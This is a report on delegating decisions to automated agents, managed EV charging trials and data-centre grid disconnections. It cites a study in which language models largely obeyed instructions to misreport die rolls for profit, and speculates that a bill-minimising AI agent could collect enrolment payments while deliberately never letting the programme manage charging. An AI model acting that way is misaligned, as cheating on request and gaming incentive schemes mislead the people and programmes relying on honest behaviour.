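However, refusing a stingy offer may also be tough bargaining, which is different from giving something up for a group. The 2017 paper by de Melo and colleagues cites a negotiation experiment in which people made their agents more demanding than they were in person. It also cites a study by Brandts and Charness that found no difference between deciding in advance and deciding in the moment in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, two games that are closer to the charging problem than dividing lottery tickets is.

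Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation also works as a commitment, because players can't abandon their plan when they feel tempted or betrayed. Commitment can't be the whole explanation, since people in the 2019 experiments cooperated more even when they could reprogram their cars. The distinction matters for chargers, whose owners can usually change the settings at any time.

### When delegation loosens restraint

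In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people a chance to cheat. Participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned 1 cent for each point reported, so honest reporting earned about 35 cents and reporting all sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it.

The researchers varied how people instructed the machine. One group wrote rules specifying which number to report for each roll. A second group chose among three sets of example data, which showed honest reporting, some cheating or constant cheating. A third group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In the first study, with 597 people, about 95 percent of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with 75 percent of those who wrote rules, 50 percent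 of those who chose data and 15 percent of those who used the dial. A second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results.

Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague goal lets people profit from cheating without having to ask for it. The figure for the dial should be read with caution, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest, and about 14 percent of people would have chosen it at random. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls, so the scoring rule doesn't explain all of it.

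Automation can also change how people treat each other. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, had 150 pairs of people steer robotic vehicles remotely in a game where somebody had to give way. Automatic braking, which left the decision to yield with the driver, made people give way more often. Automatic steering took over that decision and stopped people from learning to take turns.

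People may also approve of a cooperative setting without wanting it for themselves. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people morally preferred cars programmed to save the most lives but would rather ride in one that protected its passengers. A survey that asks whether chargers should protect the local transformer could therefore overstate how many owners would choose that setting.

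### Instructions to a language model

Written instructions are less vague than a dial setting. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people instruct an agent in their own words, about 25 percent said they had asked for some cheating, a share similar to that among people who wrote rules. Requests to cheat were not significantly more common when the agent was a machine than when it was a human.

The agents' responses differed much more. About half of the human agents refused instructions to cheat on every roll, although they were paid to comply. The language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly obeyed. Explicit prohibitions reduced their cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. Those models are now old, but a current assistant would have even less reason to refuse an owner who asked for the lowest bill, because charging at midnight is not dishonest.

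Some people let a language model decide without giving it an objective. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants handed over 41 percent of their decisions when their partners couldn't tell whether they faced a person or a model. This didn't significantly change payoffs. People who knew they were facing a model treated it about equally well whether their partner had chosen to delegate or the model had taken over at random.

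### Rules, dials and defaults

The experiments used different games, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Within the die-roll game, though, the interface alone made a large difference.

| What the user sets | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of five ready-made agents | Fernández Domingos and colleagues | 87% of groups reached the target |
| A threshold and contributions | Fernández Domingos and colleagues | 8% of agents never contributed |
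| A report for each die roll | Köbis and colleagues | About 75% of users honest |
| A choice of example data | Köbis and colleagues | About 50% honest |
| A dial from accuracy to profit | Köbis and colleagues | About 15% honest |
| Written instructions | Köbis and colleagues | About 75% honest |

Users must state what the agent will do when they give it an explicit rule, but can only guess when they give it a broad goal. Rules also have a drawback, since people who configured their own delegates in the threshold games often missed the target or overshot it.

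Interfaces can also show what other people have chosen. According to USC Viterbi's *What might sheep and driverless cars have in common* (2021), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch believe that campaigns about how peers programmed their cars might lead more owners to choose settings that protect others, because people tend to conform to social norms. By the same reasoning, an app that showed most neighbours choosing "lowest bill" might discourage the rest from cooperating.

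These studies provide little evidence about defaults, because the researchers asked participants to choose a setting. An owner who never opens the settings screen gets the objective the manufacturer selected. Carne notes that the 2019 experiments covered only owners' decisions, although manufacturers and governments may also have a role in making them.

### An app with no option for the neighbourhood

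An energy app might offer "lowest bill" and "full by 7 a.m." but no setting that takes account of the local transformer. None of these experiments involved such an app, so any conclusions about it are inferences.

An owner's choice of "lowest bill" would not show that the owner is selfish. If the threshold game had offered only the agent that never contributes, every group would have missed the target, whatever its members wanted. Similarly, bill-minimising chargers could free-ride even if their owners would have agreed to wait.

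An option such as "wait when the street is busy, but be ready by 7 a.m." would let those owners cooperate. Many might accept it in the overnight example, because every car can charge in time and waiting costs them nothing. In the early-evening example, an owner who always waits loses a net $0.10 a night, or about $37 a year, while the nine neighbours together gain $0.90 a night. Fewer owners would probably choose the option in that case, and those who did might resent the ones who didn't.

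The wording would matter as well. "Lowest bill" is a broad goal that doesn't mention the neighbours, so an owner can select it without thinking about them. A specific rule would make the consequence for them visible. Making the neighbourhood setting compulsory could backfire, however. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars* reports a similar worry from Bonnefon and colleagues that people who dislike the programming required in cars may put off buying the safer technology.

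### Small stakes, strangers and single sessions

Cheating on all ten die rolls earned a participant about 25 cents more than honesty. The nightly amounts in the street example are just as small, but they recur for years, and an owner whose car isn't ready in the morning loses much more than a few cents. People who give up a few cents in an experiment might not be as generous when it could disrupt their commute.

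The players were usually anonymous strangers, and those in the 2022 threshold game were mostly university students in Brussels. Neighbours might be more considerate because they know each other, or less forgiving if they suspect that somebody on the street always charges first.

Most sessions were single events, and even in Terrucha and colleagues' experiment the second game directly followed the first, whereas a charger's owner can change the setting after one inconvenient morning. Most participants in the 2022 experiment said they would rather play the game themselves than delegate next time, so results from people who had to delegate may not apply to people who choose to enrol in managed charging.

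Participants also learned from the instructions how their choices would affect the group. Few owners know how many homes share their transformer or when it is overloaded, and they may choose the lowest bill without realising that this could leave their neighbours worse off.

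## Field experiments on car charging and shared transformers

In 2023, the owners of 202 electric cars in Alberta joined a trial that measured how a low overnight price affects small transformers. Electric cars there were too spread out for many to share a real transformer, so Bailey and colleagues created "virtual transformers", groups of about ten cars that they treated as neighbours although the cars were scattered across the network company's territory.

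### How the Alberta trial worked

Owners volunteered through social media and other advertising, and linked their cars to a charging app called Optiwatt. They received C$50 for enrolling and C$100 for staying until the end of the year. After three months of observation, the researchers randomly assigned the cars to three groups:

- The control group (62 cars) stayed on a flat price and heard nothing more.
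- The time-of-use (TOU) group (70 cars) earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. This cut the price by about 19 percent.
- The managed group (70 cars) earned the same reward at all hours but had *managed charging*, in which a central scheduler chooses the charging times within limits that the owner sets.

Owners in the managed group could enter a departure time and a target charge. They could also press "Charge Now" to override the scheduler, but they lost that day's reward if they did.

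Every day, each virtual transformer received a random capacity limit between 12 and 24 kW. After ordinary household demand, this left enough headroom for one to three cars to charge at once. A *violation* is the amount of charging energy drawn above that headroom. If two cars drew 7 kW each for an hour and the headroom was 10 kW, the violation was 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The scheduler had the managed cars take turns charging to stay within the limit, and exceeded it only when the cars couldn't otherwise be ready on time. Drivers in the other two groups didn't know virtual transformers existed.

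The table shows average violations per virtual transformer, in kWh per hour, with standard errors in brackets. "Peak" means all hours without a TOU reward.

| Group | Hours | Before the trial | Effect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOU | Peak | 1.099 | −0.772 (0.174) | −70% |
| TOU | Off-peak | 0.723 | +0.961 (0.277) | +133% |
| Managed | Peak | 1.089 | −0.720 (0.176) | −66% |
| Managed | Off-peak | 0.740 | −0.147 (0.097) | −20%, not significant |

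The TOU result is a 133 percent increase in violations relative to earlier off-peak periods, although the paper's introduction says violations more than doubled relative to earlier peak periods. Adding the effect to the earlier off-peak average gives a shadow peak of 1.68 kWh an hour, about 53 percent above the average for the peak it replaced.

Peak and off-peak hours each cover half the day, so the two TOU effects nearly cancel out. By this calculation, TOU pricing added about 2 kWh of violations a day to an initial 22 kWh, an increase that is small compared with the uncertainty. It mainly concentrated the overload in fewer hours. Compared with the control group, the highest demand on a ten-car transformer averaged 24 percent more with TOU pricing and 17 percent less with managed charging.

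The scheduler achieved this without moving much charging out of the evening. TOU pricing reduced each car's peak-hour charging by 0.20 kWh an hour. Managed charging reduced it by only 0.05 kWh an hour, a change too small to distinguish from zero, but reduced peak violations by almost the same amount as TOU pricing. Many managed cars still charged in the evening, but fewer charged at the same time.

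### Why simultaneous demand needs a bigger transformer

To explain these results, Bailey and colleagues use a sizing rule that Boiteux and Stasi published in 1964. The capacity a transformer needs is the sum, over all the households it serves, of

q̄ᵢ + λ × Kᵢ × σᵢ

Here q̄ᵢ is household i's average demand at peak times, and σᵢ measures how much that demand varies. Kᵢ measures how closely the household's swings coincide with those of the whole group. A planner who wants overloads to be rarer uses a larger safety margin λ.

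Suppose ten households each have an average demand of 2 kW and a variability of 3 kW, and the planner sets λ at 2. If their demands vary independently, Kᵢ is about 0.32 and the transformer needs a capacity of 39 kW. If their demands rise and fall together, Kᵢ is 1 and it needs 80 kW. The second case requires about twice the capacity, even though no household uses more electricity.

Electric cars raise σᵢ in any case, because home chargers draw so much power. Time-of-use pricing can raise Kᵢ, because it gives every driver the same reason to start charging at 10 p.m. A scheduler can lower Kᵢ by making one car wait while another charges.

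Real neighbours may have a higher Kᵢ than the scattered volunteers, since they often have similar commutes. When Bailey and colleagues regrouped the TOU and control cars so that similar ones shared a virtual transformer, violations tended to be more frequent in both groups, but the additional effect of TOU pricing stayed about the same.

A fee based on each household's own highest demand doesn't solve this problem either. Swedish network companies charge such fees, and *Electric vehicle charging under household power tariffs and spot prices* (2026) simulates how cost-minimising chargers respond to them. In the simulation, the chargers keep each home's peak low, but some overloads remain because many homes charge their cars at once. A higher fee would probably not remove these overloads, according to the study.

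### Free-riding or coordination failure?

The Alberta drivers could not have been deliberately free-riding on their virtual transformers, because they didn't know about them and an overload had no consequences for anyone. It is more useful to ask how the same behaviour would affect a real street.

A TOU driver who started charging at 2 a.m. instead of 10 p.m. would have earned the same reward, about 79 cents for a typical session. If the car was still ready by morning, the driver would have neither gained nor lost by waiting, so the shadow peak was, strictly speaking, neither free-riding nor a coordination failure. It would have been a coordination failure if the drivers had shared the cost of transformer wear, as in the ten-home example.

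Bailey and colleagues reasonably call this a "coordination problem", but comparing their TOU and managed groups doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of coordination. Managed drivers earned their reward at any hour, so even without a scheduler they had no particular reason to start charging at 10 p.m. The control group had neither a scheduler nor a reward that changed with the hour, so the 17 percent reduction relative to that group is the better estimate of what scheduling achieved. The 24 percent increase is the effect of the cheap period.

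The trial did not include staggered start times for the cheap period, which would have tested the coordination explanation directly. Simulations listed by Hirth suggest that staggering would have worked. In one simulation of a South Australian network where every car was electric and every owner used a TOU tariff, 34 of 56 transformers overloaded, compared with five under a flat tariff. Staggering the start of the cheap period prevented the overloads. In another simulation, of ten US feeders, the residential peak rose by 20 percent when all cars started charging as soon as the cheap period began, but fell by 5 percent when they started at random times.

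About half of the managed group's original violations remained, and no timetable could have prevented some of them because there wasn't enough capacity to charge every car in time. On such nights, either an owner accepts a less charged battery or the transformer is overloaded, so owners' interests conflict and free-riding becomes possible. The trial doesn't show how owners would behave then, because the scheduler prioritized having cars ready by their departure times over protecting the transformer.

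### Tolerance among people who joined

Managed drivers overrode the scheduler in 44 of 5,743 home charging sessions, or 0.8 percent. But 20 cars dropped out of the managed group, compared with 9 from the TOU group and 3 from the control group.

A software fault accounts for part of the difference. Tesla blocked repeated attempts by the app to reach its system, and nine managed cars lost their connection when their owners didn't reset their passwords. Without these password problems, the dropout rates of the managed and TOU groups are not statistically different. But owners who liked the programme might have been more likely to reset their passwords, so Bailey and colleagues also repeated the analysis assuming that every car that left then charged like a control car. The reduction in peak violations shrank from 0.720 to 0.619 kWh an hour, which doesn't change the conclusion.

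At the end of the trial, the researchers offered managed charging to the owners of the 59 cars left in the control group, with a one-time payment of C$0, C$75 or C$150. Of the 35 owners who answered, 34 accepted, and 28 of those were still enrolled six months later. The size of the payment made no visible difference. These owners had already volunteered for a charging trial and stayed in it for months, so the results may overstate how willing other owners would be to supply flexibility.

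### Asking everyone in San Mateo County

In *If you build it, they may not come*, Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026) worked with Peninsula Clean Energy, an electricity supplier in San Mateo County, California. They randomly assigned 12,174 households with electric cars to different offers before asking any of them to take part. Randomising first let them measure how many owners in general would accept managed charging, and how much payment affected their decision.

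Only 1.0 percent of households enrolled with no monthly payment, and 4.6 percent enrolled when offered $40 a month, about 15 percent of a typical electricity bill. Doubling the payment from $20 to $40 barely increased enrolment. The supplier would also have to pay households that would have joined for nothing, so each additional household that the $40 offer attracts would cost it about $51 a month.

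Enrolled households could choose at each charging session whether to let the app manage it. About 20 percent never did, although they still received their payments. The other 80 percent did so at least once, but Burlig and colleagues describe active participation as sporadic at best. Across all households that received an offer, the researchers found no meaningful change in electricity use at any hour.

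The software did work when people used it. Among enrolled households, managed sessions added much less demand between midnight and 4 a.m. than unmanaged sessions, and none during the evening peak. Households chose which sessions to manage, so some of this difference may come from differences between the nights when they used the app and the nights when they didn't.

The trial's scheduler took account of when the owner needed the car, the electricity price, carbon emissions and, for homes with panels, expected solar output. It did not take account of spare capacity on the local transformer. The trial therefore measured whether people would hand over control of their charging, but not whether they would do so to help their neighbours.

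Burlig and colleagues separately estimated what 4.6 percent enrolment could achieve if the scheduler did protect the network, using capacity data for 173 feeders and assuming perfect scheduling. This enrolment would prevent overloads on 56 percent of the feeders if 5 percent of households added a home charger, but on only 9 percent of the feeders if 25 percent of households did.

A typical feeder there serves about 1,330 customers, so even low enrolment provides some cars to manage. A single street is harder to manage because it may have no enrolled cars. If ten car owners share a transformer and each independently has a 4.6 percent chance of enrolling, there is a 62 percent chance that none of them enrols.

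### Why so few households enrolled

The trial included other offers, which help to explain the refusals. All the offers in the table came with a chance to win $500.

| Offer | Share car data? | Let the app control charging? | Invited | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger price differences, whole house | No | No | 1,233 | 45 (4%) |
| Same, plus an app that records charging | Yes | No | 1,405 | 27 (2%) |
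| Larger price differences, car only | Yes | No | 1,406 | 50 (4%) |
| App that only records charging | Yes | No | 2,339 | 49 (2%) |
| Managed charging, no payment | Yes | Yes, optional | 2,269 | 21 (1%) |
| Managed charging, $5 a month | Yes | Yes, optional | 1,663 | 37 (2%) |
| Managed charging, $20 a month | Yes | Yes, optional | 968 | 41 (4%) |
| Managed charging, $40 a month | Yes | Yes, optional | 532 | 25 (5%) |

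Distrust probably reduced enrolment. Adding the recording app to the whole-house price offer roughly halved enrolment, and Burlig and colleagues suggest that customers may strongly dislike sharing data from their cars with the supplier. But the app also takes time to install and link to a car, and this comparison can't separate the effect of that effort from the effect of distrust.

A *wish for control* had an effect of similar size. Enrolment in managed charging, when it was offered without payment, was about half that in the app that only recorded charging. The households that enrolled but never let the app manage a session may also have wanted to keep control, although they could have forgotten about it.

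*Inattention* explains more of the result. Even the offer that required neither data nor control attracted only 4 percent of households. It raised the evening price, which gave some households a good reason to refuse, but it is very unlikely that 96 percent worked this out. Managed charging appealed mostly to people who already paid attention to their electricity costs. Between 68 and 85 percent of those who joined, depending on the payment, were already on an electric-car tariff, compared with about 40 percent of those who didn't. The researchers also invited 203 households to name their own price for managed charging in an auction, and fewer than 20 responded to the survey.

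Data from Rivian cars show similar habits. Gupta, Vreeland and colleagues (2025) found in *The Untapped Potential of Smart Charging* that 72 percent of home charging began when the owner plugged in, regardless of tariffs or managed charging programmes. Owners actively scheduled fewer than 26 percent of sessions. Better timing would save an owner an estimated $140 a year on average without changing when the car is plugged in. Owners who pass up that saving are not exploiting their neighbours, because they lose money themselves.

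*Free-riding* is the weakest of the four explanations. This scheduler didn't provide headroom, so households that refused it weren't leaving others to provide a shared good. The invitation promised cleaner and cheaper electricity and didn't mention neighbours or transformers. Households that refused also gave up as much as $480 a year, even though they could have switched the scheduler off at every session. A programme that protected the local transformer might face free-riding, but low enrolment in this one isn't evidence of it.

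### Volunteers and everybody else

In Alberta, 34 of 35 owners accepted managed charging, while at most one in twenty did in California. Most of the gap comes from whom the researchers asked. The Alberta volunteers came from a network with more than 600,000 customers, though most of those had no electric car, and only people interested enough to install an app entered the trial. Random assignment allows a fair comparison between groups of volunteers, but it doesn't make the volunteers typical.

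A programme's effect on a whole population depends on how many people join and how much they change their behaviour. Alberta provides good evidence on behaviour change and California on enrolment. As a rough illustration, if managed charging cuts peak demand by 17 percent when every car takes part, and the benefit shrinks in proportion to enrolment, then 4.6 percent enrolment would cut it by less than 1 percent.

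The programmes also had different defaults. Bailey and colleagues placed owners in managed charging automatically and didn't let them disable the scheduling feature, whereas owners in California had to sign up, so inattentive ones stayed out. Suppliers there can't enrol customers by default because they often don't know who has an electric car and need the owner's permission to access it. Burlig and colleagues suggest requiring owners to register powerful home chargers, which would make automatic enrolment feasible.

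### A British tariff and a British battery trial

A larger trial in Great Britain tested a commercial tariff that let the supplier, Octopus Energy, decide when to charge customers' cars. Electricity cost 7.5 pence per kWh from 11:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. and about 30 pence at other times. Simpson, Metcalfe and Schein (2024), in *Price Sensitivity and the Welfare Impacts of Managed Charging*, registered a plan to randomise 13,233 Octopus customers. Some would receive no offer, and the rest would receive an email inviting them to switch to the tariff, with a payment of £0, £5 or £50 a month. Two groups would be offered £50, and customers in one of them would lose the payment if they overrode Octopus's charging schedule.

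*AI in Charge* (Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tariff reduced households' peak-hour electricity use by 42 percent, and that all of that demand moved to cheaper and cleaner hours. Manual overrides accounted for 2.3 percent of consumption, according to Centre for Net Zero's *Forecasting the future of energy demand* (2025). Centre for Net Zero, the research institute that ran the trial, was set up by the group that sells the tariff, but random assignment limits how far this connection could have influenced the result.

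The trial used random offers to estimate the tariff's effect, so the 42 percent applies only to customers who switched because of an offer, not to all 13,233. *AI-managed EV charging could dramatically cut energy bills* (Middleton, 2025) reports that an email raised adoption by 3.4 percent among customers who had not used such tariffs before, and that 85 percent of those who switched stayed for the full year. Burlig and colleagues consider enrolment in this trial about as low as in their own. Few people in either place volunteered, but those who did mostly let the software run without overriding it. Homeowners were also comfortable with automation in a randomised trial of remotely controlled heat pumps by the innovation foundation Nesta and the Centre for Net Zero.

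The British results provide little evidence about transformers. The Octopus scheduler followed wholesale prices, and Middleton reports that household demand rose by 50 percent between 11:30 p.m. and 5:30 a.m. Whether that increase overloads a street's transformer depends on how the scheduler spreads charging over those six hours and how many neighbours have the same tariff.

Home batteries have produced a clearer shadow peak. Hirth describes a 2026 trial by Lopez Garcia and colleagues that covered 708 installations in low-income British homes. Electricity was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m., and the average household's grid demand peaked at 2 a.m., about 40 percent above the evening peak before installation. Batteries are more likely than cars to start charging at the same time because they are always plugged in, whereas cars come home at different times and don't need charging every night.

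### Software that acts without asking

The obstacle in California was getting owners to respond to an email. An AI agent authorised to manage the household's energy contracts could read the offer itself, and if it aimed to minimise the bill, it would accept $40 a month for a service that still has the car ready by 7 a.m. If inattention is the main reason for low enrolment, such agents could supply far more flexibility than their owners do.

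The same agent might also notice that enrolled households were paid even if they never let the app manage a session. About a fifth of them never did, perhaps by accident, but an agent could do this deliberately whenever managed charging was even slightly inconvenient. Paying for each delayed kilowatt-hour would remove that option.

Agents would probably respond to TOU prices more fully as well. In Alberta, about a quarter of the TOU group's home charging was still in the expensive hours, according to the estimates above. A bill-minimising agent would move most of that into the cheap period. The shadow peak would then grow, unless the agent had a reason to start later than its neighbours or a random delay like those that some charger regulations require.

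None of these trials shows whether agents would free-ride on a real transformer. In Alberta, one scheduler controlled all the managed cars, so it had no other schedulers to free-ride on. In California and Britain, the schedulers had no information about the street. A direct test would put independently controlled chargers on the same transformer, bill their owners for a share of its wear and vary how much an owner loses by waiting to charge.

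## Automatic equipment already on the grid

Nobody seems to have run that test on a street, but something similar happens on the high-voltage network whenever a line fails near a cluster of data centres. Each site has automatic equipment that protects its owner, and all of it reacts to the same drop in voltage. The combined response affects everyone on the grid.

This equipment follows fixed protection logic and doesn't learn. An engineer chooses a voltage threshold and a time limit, and the device switches to backup power when the voltage stays below the threshold for longer than the limit. If anyone is free-riding, it is the owner who approves the settings.

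### From a short circuit to a surplus of power

On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia and caused a short circuit, or *fault*. Nearby voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, and circuit breakers disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds, as they should. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, investigated what happened next and described it in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

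Many faults disappear once the line is dead, so breakers automatically close again to test it. This fault was permanent. Each attempt to restore the line caused another dip in voltage, and the area had six dips in 82 seconds. How a data centre responded depended on its equipment:

- An *uninterruptible power supply* (UPS) with batteries takes over almost instantly and returns the site to the grid when the voltage recovers, usually within milliseconds.
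- A UPS with a flywheel keeps the power on while a diesel engine starts. The site then typically stays on diesel until staff switch it back by hand.
- Some sites also count the dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, they move to backup power and stay there until staff reconnect them.

About 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres and all disconnected by the customers' own equipment. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate connections that lost between 2 and 85 MW each.

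Power stations can't cut their output that quickly, so when demand drops, their generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. In this event, frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz (Hz), against a normal 60, and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7 percent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports it.

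### Larger losses in 2025 and 2026

PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, reports another loss of about 1,500 MW on February 17, 2025. NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, put the loss at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The event of July 22, 2026 was the largest PJM has experienced. A conductor pulled out of its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), presented jointly with Dominion, the local utility, gives preliminary findings. In Dominion's timeline, 2,970 MW left the grid 24 seconds after the line first opened, and another 1,099 MW left about a minute later. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW. Texas RE's figure of roughly 3,000 MW corresponds to the first drop alone.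 Dominion's load fell by 22 percent.

According to PJM, voltage rose when the first sites left the grid, and the high voltage caused the second drop by driving more sites onto backup power. If so, each site that leaves makes it harder for its neighbours to stay connected. But the breakers had also tried to restore the line 10 to 15 seconds before the second drop, and that could have caused it instead.

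Frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour. In August, PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, but by November, when it was asking for new rules, PJM (2026) described the same kind of event as a serious threat. The two descriptions can be reconciled because frequency stayed far inside the 58.8 to 61.2 Hz range in which PJM wants data centres to operate normally, but PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of such load and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

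### Are the settings too sensitive?

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, called the data centres "too sensitive" to voltage and said they disconnect too early. In his view, they should stay on the grid after a routine fault that breakers clear properly.

Bauer lists several reasons for the owners' settings that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, gave NERC. Servers that keep running without cooling after a voltage disturbance can overheat. Designers also follow the ITIC curve, an industry chart of the voltage changes that computer equipment should tolerate. Under that curve, equipment has to survive a dip below 70 percent of normal voltage for only about 20 milliseconds. The dips of 2024 were deeper and lasted two to three times as long, so a UPS that switched to batteries was working as designed.

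Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes the incentive in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*: "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything." The data centre's own records don't show the disturbance as a problem, but power stations and grid operators have to deal with it.

But Savalia disagrees that excessive sensitivity explains the 2024 event. He blames the lack of coordination between the utility's protection scheme, which repeatedly tried to restore the line, and the data centres' scheme, which counted voltage dips. The industry also copied designs from one campus to the next, so many sites disconnected at the same time. Identical software similarly led the language-model agents to crowd onto one server.

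The timing of the dips supports his argument. No 60-second period in the 2024 event contained more than four dips, so a counter set to trip at five dips per minute would not have triggered. About 84 percent of the lost demand disconnected at the third dip. Better-matched settings might have prevented most of the loss without requiring any site to accept a deeper or longer dip.

### Is ride-through an under-provided public good?

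A site that stays connected during a disturbance helps to keep the frequency stable for everyone, but it alone bears the risk to its equipment. Suppose that this risk costs a data centre $1,000 a year, and that staying connected reduces the expected cost of disturbances across the grid by $10,000 a year. If the data centre bears 1 percent of that cost, staying connected saves it $100, for a net loss of $900, so its owner will choose settings that disconnect it early. But if 60 such sites all stayed connected, each would save $6,000 at a cost of $1,000. Disconnecting early would therefore be free-riding, and the grid would get too little frequency support.

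These amounts are invented. The incident reports don't give the cost to an owner of riding through a dip, or the probability that a larger event would cause a blackout. The three Virginia events caused no widespread outage, so the benefit of preventing such events is mostly a lower risk of a more serious one.

The cost probably varies widely between sites. Savalia writes that some changes need only tuning, some need new firmware from the equipment's manufacturer, and others need a redesign that takes years. Some existing equipment can't ride through at all. An owner who has to pay for a redesign that mainly benefits others has a clear reason to free-ride.

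A counter that sends a site to diesel for hours after a routine fault is a different case, because the owner might save fuel and staff time by raising the count even if every other site kept its old settings. If so, the failure is one of coordination, or of not knowing how the utility restores its lines. Some owners may still prefer a low count, since every dip makes the UPS work again. It seems likely that the Virginia events included both problems, but the published records don't show how much demand to assign to each.

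Gaps in the rules made it easier for data centres to disconnect early. NERC's standards did not apply to them in any of the three events, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) complained in June 2026 that PJM's tariff contained no ride-through requirement for them. Local utilities do have some rules. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) lists one from Dominion that requires large electronic customers to be able to ride through at least six attempts to restore a line. It is unclear how many of the sites that disconnected in July were subject to it.

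Wind and solar plants had the same problem earlier. Their inverters, which connect them to the grid, disconnected during minor disturbances. In 2019, PJM and its stakeholders approved voluntary guidelines, but Savalia points out that such equipment eventually became subject to mandatory standards. That history is a reason to doubt that data-centre owners will change expensive settings voluntarily.

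### New rules for data centres

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued its most serious type of alert. Data centres were disconnecting from the grid within seconds, leaving little or no time to respond, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions for the companies that plan and run the grid. These include collecting data centres' protection settings, installing fault recorders and working with customers to improve ride-through as far as their equipment permits. The companies had to report their progress by August 3 but face no penalty for failing to act. The alert places no obligation on the data centres.

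The alert therefore mainly addresses coordination. Planners who know when each site will disconnect can look for settings that clash with their own, but the alert gives owners no reason to accept more risk. The July event came 11 weeks after the alert and before the reporting deadline, so it isn't a fair test of the alert.

Texas has gone further by making ride-through compulsory. *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) reported the state regulator's approval in July, and the rules took effect on August 1. As Egan and Choi summarise them, a data centre may reduce its demand during a deep voltage dip but must return to more than 90 percent of its previous level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. A site that switched to diesel for hours after a covered dip would break the rule.

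A requirement like this addresses free-riding, because owners have to contribute whether or not it pays them. It also helps coordination by giving designers and grid planners the same numbers. However, this one exempts sites that were operating or had approval to connect by November 14, 2025, along with some that had already signed connection agreements. One part isn't fully enforced until 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, wrote in November that the first sites built to the Texas standard were about to come online, so there is no measured effect yet.

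On November 16, PJM proposed rules that would also cover existing sites, giving them a year to comply. PJM says the rules would have reduced the impact of the July event if data centres had followed them. That is plausible, but it is PJM's own estimate.

National standards will take longer. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file its first standards for data centres by the end of 2026 and a plan for further ones by March 1, 2027. The first set won't include minimum ride-through requirements. It would apply to sites of 50 MW or more, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reported that NERC and PJM had both sent their proposals to FERC in November.

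The 50 MW threshold could matter because the connections that dropped out in 2024 lost an average of about 25 MW each. NERC's draft counts all the connections at one site together, which would bring some of them over the threshold, but a group of smaller sites could still drop out at the same moment without any of them being covered.

### Random delays in Britain

Britain's rules for electric vehicle chargers address a similar problem of simultaneous switching. The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace chargers to wait for a random time, up to ten minutes by default, before they start charging or change their power. The delay can be extended remotely to 30 minutes, and the owner can override it.

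Suppose a million cars are set to start charging at 11:30 p.m., at 7 kilowatts (kW) each. Without a delay, demand would jump by 7,000 MW at once. If delays spread the starts over ten minutes, demand would rise by about 12 MW a second, which power stations can follow much more easily. The delays barely affect owners, and they remedy a coordination failure by stopping identical devices from making identical choices, as the different numbers given to the language-model agents do.

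A random delay does very little for the transformer on a street. If ten cars each need two hours of charging and start at random within ten minutes, all ten charge together for at least 110 minutes, and the transformer has to supply an extra 70 kW during that time. Even with the 30-minute maximum, they overlap for at least 90 minutes. Preventing an overload would take delays of several hours or a charging timetable.

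The rule doesn't address free-riding either, since an owner who benefits from charging in the early evening can still do so ten minutes later. Measurements of its effect on British streets are hard to find. The simulations in which random start times lowered the evening peak are only indirect evidence, because they didn't test this delay.

### Power limits in Germany

Since January 2024, section 14a of Germany's energy law has let local network operators temporarily limit new home chargers, heat pumps and batteries when they threaten to overload the local network. The operator must still allow each device at least 4.2 kW, and it can't limit the household's ordinary consumption. In return, the household pays lower network charges, and the operator can't refuse or delay connecting a new device because the local network is short of capacity.

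This addresses free-riding because a charger can't gain by ignoring the limit while its neighbours comply. The household pays lower charges in return for accepting the arrangement. The limit also contains the damage when chargers fail to coordinate, but it doesn't assign cars to different time slots as a scheduler would.

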